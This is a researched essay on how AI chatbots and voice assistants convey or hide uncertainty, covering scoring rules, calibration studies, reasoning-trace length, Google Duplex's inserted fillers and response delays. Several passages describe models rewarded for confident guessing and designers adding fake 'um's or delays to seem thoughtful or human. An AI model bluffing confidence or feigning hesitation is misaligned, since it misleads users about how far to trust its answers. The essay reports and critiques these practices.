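The model that always guesses wins on the usual score, even though it gives 24 wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose the other scoring rule as a remedy. Each question states a confidence target t, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. An answer with probability p of being correct then earns p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t) points on average, which is positive only if p is greater than t. For a target of 75 per cent, the penalty is 3 points; the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3. People already face a similar penalty in conversation when others catch them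 in a confident error, but a model faces one only if the test includes it.

The argument is about incentives and includes no measurement of how much test scores shape what models write. It also explains the rarity of "I don't know" better than the rarity of "I think". A grader who only looks for the right name would presumably accept "I think it was Goethe", so the hedge wouldn't lower the model's score.

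### Probabilities that the reader doesn't see

A language model can write a fluent answer even when it gave that answer a low probability. It may have given "Goethe" a probability of 98 per cent, but chosen the author of the obscure play from five names with 20 per cent each. The reader sees one name in both cases. Asking again can reveal the difference, as it did with the three birthdays.

The probabilities a language model gives to possible answers can be quite well calibrated. Kalai and colleagues reprint graphs for GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model, on multiple-choice questions. After the first stage of training, its probabilities closely matched the share of answers that were right. They matched less well after later training with rewards. The first stage favours calibration because a model that systematically gave some texts too much probability could improve its training score by lowering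 those probabilities.

A calibrated model can still make many mistakes. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model that has completed only the first stage of training to get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. A model can't work out a birthday from a pattern, so if it hasn't learned a particular one, it can only spread its probability over many dates, and whichever date it picks will probably be wrong.

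The probability a model gives to a word differs from the probability that a statement is true. A model may divide its probability between "Goethe" and "Johann Wolfgang von Goethe", which makes the answer look less certain than it is. It may also give a high probability to a mistake that is common in writing, much as "Sydney" comes quickly to people asked for the capital of Australia.

### What readers make of an explanation

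Steyvers and colleagues tested how much of this hidden information reaches readers. They had GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answer multiple-choice questions on school and professional subjects, and GPT-4o mini answer trivia questions. For multiple choice, they measured the model's confidence as the probability it gave to the letter it chose. For trivia, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability it gave to "true".

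The researchers then recruited 122 people in the United States and showed each of them forty questions with the model's answers and usual explanations, but not the probabilities. The participants estimated how likely each answer was to be right.

To compare people with models, the researchers calculated how often a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. This would happen half the time by chance.

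| | Model's own probability | Readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 75 | 59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 75 | 60 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 78 | 59 |

The models' probabilities therefore contained a good deal of information about which answers were right, but the explanations conveyed little of it. In the invented quiz, where 80 per cent of answers are right, a reader who has only the delivery to go on, and finds it equally smooth every time, can do no better than give each answer an 80 per cent chance of being right. The real readers also had the content of the explanations, which may be why they did slightly better than chance.

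Readers also tended to overestimate the models. For GPT-3.5, their estimates missed the actual share of right answers by about 29 percentage points on average, and people who thought they knew the subject did no better. The choice of questions may account for some of this. The researchers picked questions for which the model's probabilities ranged from low to high, and the models got only 50 to 63 per cent of them right. Someone who expected a chatbot to do as well as it does on easier questions would have overestimated its accuracy on these. But the choice of questions can't explain why readers were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

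In a second experiment, with 179 new participants, the researchers told the models to write "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and varied the length of the explanations. The long explanations were typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. A third version gave only the answer and the statement of confidence, in about nine words.

Readers trusted answers less when the model wrote that it was less sure. They also trusted longer explanations more, though the extra words didn't help them. They ordered 54 out of 100 pairs correctly with long explanations and 57 with the bare statements, a difference that could easily be chance. Longer explanations thus had the opposite effect from long pauses before spoken answers, which make a speaker seem less sure.

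Both figures are low partly because the researchers assigned the hedges regardless of the model's probability. A right answer was about as likely as a wrong one to come with "I am not sure". Like Brennan and Williams's edited recordings, this design measures how people use the cues, not how accurate the cues are. To estimate the effect of honest hedges, Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings of answers whose wording happened to match the model's probability. Readers' calibration and discrimination both improved for all three models. However, no reader saw a consistent set of matched hedges, and someone who did might learn to rely on them more.

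Even matched hedges didn't help people answer the multiple-choice questions themselves. Participants chose the model's answer 82 per cent of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model's answer would have been right 39 per cent of the time. A warning that an answer is doubtful is most useful to someone who can check the answer elsewhere.

### Making the wording match

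The models in that experiment date from 2022 to 2024, and newer ones may hedge differently. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) is a broader study, with 16 models and ten sets of questions. It tests whether a model's wording matches its internal uncertainty, measured by asking the model the same question again.

One method splits a model's reply into separate claims. A second model rates how decisively the reply states each claim, from 0 to 1. Researchers then collect twenty more replies to the same question from the first model, and use the share that agree with a claim as that model's confidence in it. The reply's score is 1 minus the average gap between decisiveness and confidence.

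GPT-4o mini, for example, named A.R. Rahman as the producer of the Indian film *Yuva*, but he wrote its music. The reply was fully decisive (1.0), but the model's confidence was only 0.40 because many of its further replies named other people. The gap of 0.60 gives a score of 0.40. Asked who wrote the screenplay of *Partner*, the same model replied "Uncertain, but maybe Kumaar". That was also wrong, but it scores 0.85 because its decisiveness (0.25) was close to the model's confidence (0.10).

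The method can give misleading scores. When asked who wrote *The New Troy*, the model replied that the author was uncertain, and it gave much the same answer in nearly all its further replies. The method counted this consistency as a confidence of 1.0 and scored the reply 0.35 for sounding too doubtful. The correct answer is Alexandre Dumas, so the doubt was justified.

Liu and colleagues compare models by averaging their scores so that every level of confidence counts equally. A model that always sounded certain would get 0.5. Without instructions to express uncertainty, the 16 models averaged between 0.36 and 0.54. They often sounded almost fully decisive even when their replies to the same question disagreed.

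Telling the models to hedge when uncertain helped somewhat. Liu and colleagues then tried twelve additions to that instruction, one of which allowed fillers and phrases such as "uh" and "I guess", but only where they matched the model's actual confidence. The scores, averaged over three sets of questions, were:

| | Instruction to hedge | With fillers allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.59 | 0.63 |
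| GPT-4o mini | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.56 | 0.58 |

The instruction to use fillers improved all five models, but mostly by a little, and several other additions worked as well or better. The fillers may not have caused the improvement, since the instruction also reminded the models to match their confidence, and "I guess" is an ordinary hedge. A model's written "uh" is also easier to fake than a spoken one, because it neither comes from a delay in finding a word nor signals one.

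The method named in *MetaFaith*'s title did better. One model writes instructions for another. The instructions describe the second model as keenly aware of its own uncertainty and list hedges with percentages, such as 71% for "likely" and 92% for "almost certain". On questions such as who produced a film, this raised four models' scores from 0.51–0.60 to 0.63–0.75. The list of hedges alone produced roughly half to four fifths of the improvement.

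These scores are less impressive than they look. Suppose a model added "the chances are about even", a hedge with a decisiveness of 0.5, to every answer. If its confidence were spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average gap would be 0.25 and the score 0.75, though a reader couldn't use the hedge to tell which answers to trust. The score can therefore rise from 0.5 towards 0.75 because a model hedges more in general, as well as because it hedges the answers it is less confident in.

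Three graduate students compared 120 pairs of replies, and in 83 per cent of cases they thought the new method conveyed the model's confidence more helpfully than the simple instruction. They didn't have to say which answers were correct. A model that answered "Sydney" twenty times and stated it firmly would also earn a perfect score, because the measure compares the wording with the model's confidence, not with the facts.

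### Long reasoning as a substitute for a pause

Many newer models, called reasoning models, do something that resembles a pause by writing out intermediate steps, often called a reasoning trace, before they answer. Each token takes about the same time, but the number of tokens varies greatly between questions, so the wait for an answer can vary too. In *The Reasoning Tax* (2026), the trace accounted for a median of 94.7 per cent of the cost of running such models.

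Some evidence suggests that the length of a model's reasoning trace reflects how difficult people find a question. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) compared models with people on questions that required choosing the best explanation. GPT-OSS-120B produced more tokens on questions that took people longer, after controlling for question length. But *Pseudowords as probes* (2026), which used invented words, found no general match between the number of tokens and people's response times.

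A long reasoning trace often means that the answer is likely to be wrong. Across six sets of mathematics problems, *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found more errors in longer responses, even among those that finished well before the length limit. On four tests in *U-Space* (2026), the median trace was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long for wrong answers as for right ones, but the lengths overlapped so much that length was a weak guide to whether any single answer was right.

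Long reasoning traces may accompany mistakes partly because hard problems lead to both. To account for this, *ShorterBetter* (2025) had two small models answer each of 150 problems ten times, and compared only problems that a model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong. On the same problem, wrong responses were longer by about 5,500 tokens for one model and 5,900 for the other. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) also found that wrong responses to the same question were longer, in a group of ten models. So, at least in mathematics and science, a long trace is stronger evidence of a wrong answer than a pause that only shows the question is hard.

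The meaning of a long reasoning trace depends on the model. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) divided each model's answers to 500 mathematics problems into ten groups by trace length. DeepSeek-R1 was right 93 per cent of the time in its best groups, which were fairly short, and 44 per cent in the longest. It was also less accurate in the very shortest group than in the best ones. Qwen3-30B-Thinking routinely writes long traces, which a reader could mistake for a sign of trouble, but it was still right 84 per cent of the time in its longest group, only a few points below its best.

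In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), length ranked the right answer above the wrong one in 84 to 93 out of 100 pairs on the same kind of mathematics problems, depending on the model. The readers in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues did far worse, though their questions were different and these pairs mixed easy problems with hard ones. But length transferred less well to other sets of questions than the other signals tested. A rule fitted to one set could therefore fail on another, just as a 12-second limit for eyewitnesses failed when the line-up changed.

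### "Wait" and "maybe"

Reasoning traces also contain words that sound like doubt. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) found that "wait" was the most common word that went with expressions of uncertainty in the traces of four models, followed by "maybe". A person who says "wait" has usually noticed a problem, but the word is harder to interpret in a trace.

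*Oops, Wait* (2026) tracked the probability of the right answer through a model's reasoning trace and looked for the point where it jumped. "Wait" appeared both before the jump, when the model was still changing course, and after it, when the model was checking an answer it had already reached. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) likewise found that "wait" and "but" were among the most frequent markers both before and after the model settled on its answer. "Wait" therefore often marks a routine check rather than doubt.

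Ordinary hedges look somewhat more useful. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) found that hedges and words such as "however" were more common in wrong responses. *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (2026) found the same for "might" and "could". These comparisons don't show whether hedges help predict errors once the difficulty of the question is taken into account.

*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) made a stricter comparison, holding the model, the question and the length of the trace constant. On one set of tasks, traces with wrong answers contained about 0.44 more hedges per 1,000 characters than traces with right answers. On another, the estimated difference was 0.82, but the margin of error included zero. Signs of self-correction showed no reliable difference on either set. Hedges may therefore carry some information of their own, but a reader would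 not notice a difference of one hedge in more than 2,000 characters.

Depending on the product, readers see a model's full reasoning trace, a summary of it or only the answer. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), the group that read DeepSeek-R1's full traces reported more mental demand, effort and frustration than the groups that read summaries or other explanations. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) points out that most research judges reasoning by measures such as accuracy and coherence, which don't show whether it helps people evaluate an answer.

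People might even trust an answer more when its trace is long, although such answers are more likely to be wrong. Readers in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues trusted long explanations more, but those explanations were written after the answer, so it is a guess that people would treat traces the same way. It would be easy to test this by showing people long and short traces for the same question.

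### A percentage instead of a pause

A model could state its confidence in each written answer as a percentage instead of imitating speech. If the percentages were well calibrated, they could be more useful than any spoken hesitation.

The invented quiz can show how much more useful. In that quiz 80 out of 100 answers are right, and 20 answers contain a filler, of which 8 are wrong. Now suppose a model also gets 80 right but labels its answers with percentages:

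| Label | Answers | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 57 | 3 |
| 75% | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| 40% | 20 | 8 | 12 |
| All answers | 100 | 80 | 20 |

A reader with time to check 20 answers, and no sign of doubt to go by, would find about 4 of the 20 mistakes. They would find 8 by checking the answers with fillers, and 12 by checking those labelled 40 per cent.

The example assumes percentages that are calibrated and good at separating right answers from wrong ones. Prompting current models for percentages isn't enough to get ones like these. Steyvers and colleagues cite earlier research in which the confidence expressed in models' words or numbers was less accurate than the probabilities read directly from the model. Liu and colleagues also tested percentages that models generated when prompted, and these were a poor match for the decisiveness of the models' wording.

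A language model can state 95% confidence as easily as 40%, whether or not it knows the answer, whereas a speaker who is stuck for a name can't easily avoid pausing. But developers can ask a model thousands of questions with known answers in a day, which nobody can do with a stranger, and count how many of the answers labelled 40% are right. The result holds only for questions like the ones in the test, so percentages that are reliable for trivia may mislead someone asking about a medicine.

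## Voice assistants that say "um"

A voice assistant could say "um" when its answer is doubtful, as a person would. In 2003 Swerts and colleagues imagined someone asking a talking computer who invented the telephone. The computer might mistake "telephone" for "telegraph", and even if it recognised the word, a web search might turn up Reis, Bourseul and Gray as well as Bell. The researchers thought users might forgive a wrong answer more readily if the system had signalled that the answer was uncertain, but spoken systems of the time usually didn't.

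A designer can make a voice assistant say "Alexander Graham Bell" fluently even when the answer is doubtful, add an occasional "uh" to sound natural, or say "uh" only when it has calculated that the answer may well be wrong. *Fillers in Spoken Language Understanding* (2023), a survey, warns that with the first option, a machine may express confidence in something false. A listener who hears a single "Uh, Alexander Graham Bell" can't tell whether the "uh" signals doubt or was added to sound natural.

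### Google Duplex

In May 2018 Google presented Duplex, a system that phoned hair salons and restaurants to make bookings. In a demonstration call quoted by Quartz (2018), it said "Umm, I'm looking for something around May 3rd" and asked for a time "between 10am and, uh, 12pm". A person might say "uh" there while checking a diary, but Duplex presumably had the times from the start.

*Google Duplex* (Leviathan and Matias, 2018) describes a system that added fillers when it joined very different units of sound or inserted an artificial wait. Leviathan and Matias say the fillers let the system signal that it was still processing and made conversations sound more familiar and natural. An "uh" added at a join between two sounds does not indicate whether the sentence is right.

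Duplex also hesitated in a way that was closer to real uncertainty. When the other person said something like "hello?" and expected an instant reply, it switched to faster, less reliable models. In extreme cases it used a rough approximation to reply within a tenth of a second, usually more hesitantly, "as a person would do if they didn't fully understand". Leviathan and Matias don't report how often the hesitant replies were wrong. Duplex called in a human operator for bookings it couldn't complete.

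Scientific American reports that the receptionist in a call Google played at its developer conference had no idea she was talking to a machine, and that critics objected to this most. Listeners who mistake the machine for a person will naturally interpret its "um" as they would a person's.

Some newer systems produce fillers without anyone inserting them by hand. They generate speech piece by piece, much as a chatbot generates text. *Evaluating Text-to-Speech Synthesis from a Large Discrete Token-based Speech Language Model* (2024) counts the fillers and pauses in such speech. A model trained on recordings of ordinary conversation may say "uh" where people tend to, for example before an unusual name. Its fillers could then be slightly informative by accident, because obscure facts are hard for both people and machines. They would probably not signal a mistake such as naming Sydney as Australia's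 capital, which people say without hesitating.

An outsider can test whether an assistant's fillers are informative, without knowing how it produces them, by asking a few hundred questions with known answers and comparing the filler rates in right and wrong answers. If the assistant's answers followed the pattern in the invented quiz, 200 questions would usually be enough to detect the difference. The tester would have to listen to the recordings because automatic transcripts often omit fillers.

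### How hesitant synthetic speech sounds

In *Where's the uh, hesitation?*, Kirkland, Lameris and colleagues (2022) used a synthetic voice trained on an Irishman's unscripted monologues. They took eight sentences, such as "I think that's the more accurate version", and produced each with no filler, with "uh" at the start, or with "uh" in the middle ("the more uh, accurate version"). They produced each version at every combination of three pitch levels and three speeds, making 216 clips. Thirty-four listeners rated each clip on a slider from "very hesitant" to "very confident".

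Clips without a filler sounded most confident, and those with "uh" in the middle sounded least confident. Higher pitch and slower speech also made the voice sound less sure. The filler had the largest effect, but the clips differed only modestly in speed (about 3.2 syllables a second in the slow clips and 3.8 in the fast ones), and a larger difference might have had more effect. The effect of pitch is also hard to interpret because the software set the melody of each sentence, and some high-pitched clips may have sounded doubtful because they ended on a rise.

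*From Delays to Densities* cites this experiment as evidence that the same cues work in synthetic speech as in human speech. The effects do go in the same direction, but the experiment had no human voice for comparison, so it can't show that they are equally strong.

In *Pardon my disfluency*, Kirkland, Gustafson and Székely (2023) used longer clips of a synthetic voice giving lectures or outdoor instructions. Twenty listeners rated the voice as less confident when it said "um", and were less willing to rely on it to teach them something. Repeated words affected how competent the voice seemed in general, but "um" had no detectable effect.

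In a second experiment, 32 new listeners heard lectures with repeated words but no "um". For half of them, the voice also apologised for being anxious. The average ratings of general competence, from 1 to 7, were:

| | Fluent | Four repetitions | Eight, of common kinds | Eight, some of unusual kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No apology | 5.69 | 4.69 | 4.13 | 3.38 |
| Apology for anxiety | 5.13 | 5.19 | 4.63 | 4.81 |

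Repetitions lowered the rating by up to 2.3 points without the apology, but with it the differences were small enough to be chance. Each group had only 16 listeners, but the pattern resembles the earlier finding that people made allowances for a speaker who couldn't recognise everyday objects. Although a synthetic voice can't be nervous, Kirkland and her colleagues conclude that listeners attribute states such as anxiety even to speakers they know aren't real people.

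### Playing a game with a hesitant machine

These listeners only rated recordings, but in *Talking to...uh...um...Machines* (Jacka, Peña and colleagues, 2025), people in Ireland played an online game with a speech agent. The paper reports 61 participants but analyses 56, which is also the total of the two groups it describes (30 and 26).

The players and the agent took turns naming pictures on a grid for the other to find. The agent was a set of recorded synthetic phrases, although a "Finding partner..." screen suggested a live partner. It named its pictures fluently for one group of players and began with "uh" or "um" for the other. The pictures showed common objects and the recordings were fixed in advance, so the agent's hesitations did not come from difficulty naming the objects.

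Players rated the agent before and after the game. The two agents started with similar ratings for competence and dependability. The fluent agent's ratings then fell, while the hesitant agent's hardly changed. The paper's summary says that players perceived the hesitant agent as more competent, but they didn't think better of it than they had at the start. Fluency made no reliable difference to how human or how flexible the agents seemed.

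Jacka and colleagues expected the hesitant agent to seem less competent. They suggest that hesitation suited a game in which neither partner could see the whole grid, but this is a guess, because they didn't interview the players. The result doesn't directly contradict the experiments with recorded lectures, because players were judging a partner in a simple game and had no reason to wonder whether it knew its subject.

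The researchers also tested whether hesitation changed how people spoke to the agent. Sometimes the grid contained a small bone and a large one. The player needed to say "small bone" if the agent could see both, but "bone" was enough if the large one was visible only to the player. The researchers expected players to pay more attention to what a hesitant agent could see, and so leave out the unnecessary "small" more often.

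There was no sign of this. With either agent, players often said "small" when they didn't need to, and the odds of saying it were about twice as high when the agent could see the larger object too. Jacka and colleagues suggest that the hesitant agent may have made players more self-centred, since they seemed to say the unnecessary "small" to it more often. But the estimates are very imprecise and are consistent with no effect, so although hesitation changed what players thought of the agent, it didn't reliably change how they spoke to it.

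### Waiting for a machine

A machine can also hesitate silently, by taking longer to reply. Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans (2020), in *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions*, found that people interpret such delays differently depending on who is predicting. In one of their seven experiments, 486 people imagined working as sales officers and read forecasts from a colleague or an algorithm. Some forecasts came "immediately" and others "after a long pause". The average ratings of accuracy, from 1 to 7, were:

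| | Quick | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Colleague | 3.34 | 4.85 |
| Algorithm | 4.91 | 4.69 |

A delay raised the colleague's rating by 1.51 points, whereas slow quiz answers make people seem less sure. This is probably because a good forecast takes thought, while thinking longer doesn't usually help someone remember a fact such as who wrote *Faust*.

The delay lowered the algorithm's rating by only 0.22 points. In two other experiments, with 100 people each, the effect on algorithms was too small to distinguish from chance. So the evidence that people don't rate machines higher for a delay is stronger than the evidence that they rate them much lower for it.

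Most participants thought forecasting was hard for a person (81 per cent) but easy for an algorithm (79 per cent). They believed that a slow forecast took more effort from either, but the extra effort made only a person's forecast seem better. When the researchers described forecasts as difficult because little information was available, participants rated slow ones as more accurate than quick ones, on average across colleagues and algorithms.

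Repeated delays lowered ratings more than a single delay did. Efendić and colleagues showed 236 people twelve football predictions by an algorithm that was either always quick or always slow. People rated the slow algorithm 0.44 points lower than the quick one after the first prediction and 0.78 points lower after the last.

These participants read about most of the delays instead of experiencing them. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* tested real delays on 240 people, who used a chatbot for tasks such as writing slogans and advising a coworker. Replies began after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. People who waited 2 seconds rated the answers as less thoughtful and less useful than those who waited longer. Participants often took a delay as a sign of deliberation, though a long wait sometimes frustrated them or made them doubt the system. Both sets of results fit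 the same explanation if people think writing and advice are harder for a machine than forecasting.

The researchers set the delays, so a longer wait didn't mean the model had done more computation. Tan, one of the researchers, told Washington Square News (2026) that a designer could make a model seem more powerful than it is just by slowing it down.

That trick may not work outside the laboratory. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, analysed a French government website where visitors compare two anonymous chatbots' answers and vote for one. The site sometimes showed a stored answer all at once instead of word by word. The same text won 57 per cent of its decisive votes when it appeared gradually and 29 per cent when it appeared at once, and visitors more often called the instant version superficial or incorrect. But when busy servers slowed answers that were already appearing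 gradually, the slower answers did not do detectably better in the votes. Doubling the wait made visitors 1.3 percentage points less likely to ask a follow-up question.

A spoken answer always takes time to say, so the penalty for instant text has no obvious counterpart in speech. The experiments on waiting also used text, and none tested a voice assistant that pauses before answering a factual question. Listeners might think the assistant was searching during the pause, or blame the internet connection.

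### An "um" that has nothing to do with the answer

A listener who has learned from the people in the invented quiz expects an answer to be right 60 per cent of the time after a filler and 85 per cent of the time otherwise. Suppose a machine puts "um" into a fifth of its answers at random, and is right 80 per cent of the time either way. Out of every 100 answers, the listener trusts the 20 with an "um" too little and the other 80 slightly too much.

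The squared error of the listener's estimates measures the damage. A right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so an estimate of 80 per cent has an error of 0.04 if the answer is right and 0.64 if it is wrong. The averages are:

| The machine's fillers | Listener's estimates | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| More common in wrong answers, as with people | 60% or 85% | 0.15 |
| None | 80% | 0.16 |
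| Random | 60% or 85% | 0.17 |

So random fillers do as much harm here as informative ones do good. A user who acts only on answers that seem at least 70 per cent likely to be right would ignore 20 of the machine's answers, 16 of them correct. Without fillers, the same user would have acted on all 20.

This harm occurs only if listeners judge a machine's voice the way they judge a person's. The experiments with synthetic voices don't show that they do, because a listener can agree that a voice sounds hesitant without believing what it says any less. The research on forecasts also shows that people can interpret the same delay differently when it comes from a machine. But listeners may not always realise they are hearing a machine. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), a study of phone scams, participants could barely distinguish AI voices from human ones, and many were very confident in their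 judgements.

An experiment could settle the question by playing listeners the same synthetic answers, with "um" added at random, and telling half of them that the speaker is a person and half that it is a machine. Listeners would decide whether to accept each answer or look it up. If both groups looked up the answers with "um" more often, and by a similar margin, they would be interpreting the machine's "um" as they would a person's. Showing them the correct answer after each decision would reveal how soon they learned to ignore the fillers, as listeners in the Dutch eye-tracking study learned one speaker's odd use of "uh".

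Developers could avoid the problem by tying fillers to the machine's confidence, as Liu and colleagues tried to do in written text. Drawing on the 2022 experiment, Kirkland and colleagues propose using fillers for large changes in apparent certainty and adjusting pitch and speed for smaller ones. For example, an assistant might speak a little more slowly when an answer has a 75 per cent chance of being right, and add "uh" when the chance is 40 per cent.

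An assistant's hesitation would be only as informative as the confidence estimate behind it. Makers might also have a commercial reason to leave the hesitation out, if customers hear it as incompetence. And users can't tell from an "uh" what the assistant is unsure about. If it may have misheard a question about the telephone, it would do better to ask, "Did you say telephone or telegraph?"

### The user's own "um"

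Voice assistants can also miss hesitation in people's speech. Suppose a user says an appointment is on "uh, the fourteenth". The speech recogniser, which turns speech into text, may leave out the "uh". If the assistant works only from that text, it has no sign that the user hesitated and may not check the date. Saying "I think it's the fourteenth" would be safer, because recognisers normally keep hedges such as "I think".

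Kumar, Mishra and Lone (2026), in *Simple Features and Honest Calibration for Ambivalence and Hesitancy Recognition in Video*, studied 1,427 videos of people answering questions about their own habits. Only 7 per cent of the transcripts contained any fillers. The speech recogniser Whisper produced the transcripts, and recognisers learn to write clean text, without fillers.

The paper doesn't report how many videos really contained a filler, but a rough estimate is possible. Martins, Pisaia and colleagues (2026), in *Audio-Text Cross-Attention with Psycholinguistic Support Features for Ambivalence/Hesitancy Recognition*, put the average answer at about 130 words. At about 2 fillers per 100 words, the lower of the two rates given earlier for conversational English, an average answer would contain nearly three. If fillers occurred at random, about 93 per cent of answers would contain at least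 one. The true figure is probably lower, because some people rarely say "um", but it is very unlikely to be near 7 per cent.

Instructing a speech recogniser to keep fillers such as "um" helps only partly. The 2024 study of speech models adjusted Whisper's instructions to do this, but Whisper still missed some fillers. Martins and colleagues therefore measured pauses, pitch and loudness directly from the audio.

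The missing fillers carry information. *The importance of fillers for text representations of speech transcripts* (2020) found that fillers helped a program predict how confident speakers in recorded monologues seemed to other people. The speakers may have felt more or less confident than they seemed.

When Whisper leaves out an "um", the times it records for the surrounding words still show a gap. Kumar and colleagues used these gaps to predict which videos showed ambivalence or hesitancy. They report an average precision of 0.718, a measure of how well the program ranked hesitant videos above the others. A random ranking would score about 0.61, because 61 per cent of the test videos were hesitant, so the gaps helped only modestly. They added almost nothing to the full system, which already used the words and sound. These speakers were also hesitating over whether to change their habits,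 which may sound different from doubt about a fact such as a date.

A gap also doesn't show whether the speaker said "um" or stayed silent. Brennan and Williams found that this difference affected how sure speakers seemed to listeners. An assistant can tell the two apart only if it uses the sound as well as the transcript. Duplex used both, but Leviathan and Matias don't say whether it treated a receptionist's "um" as a sign of doubt.
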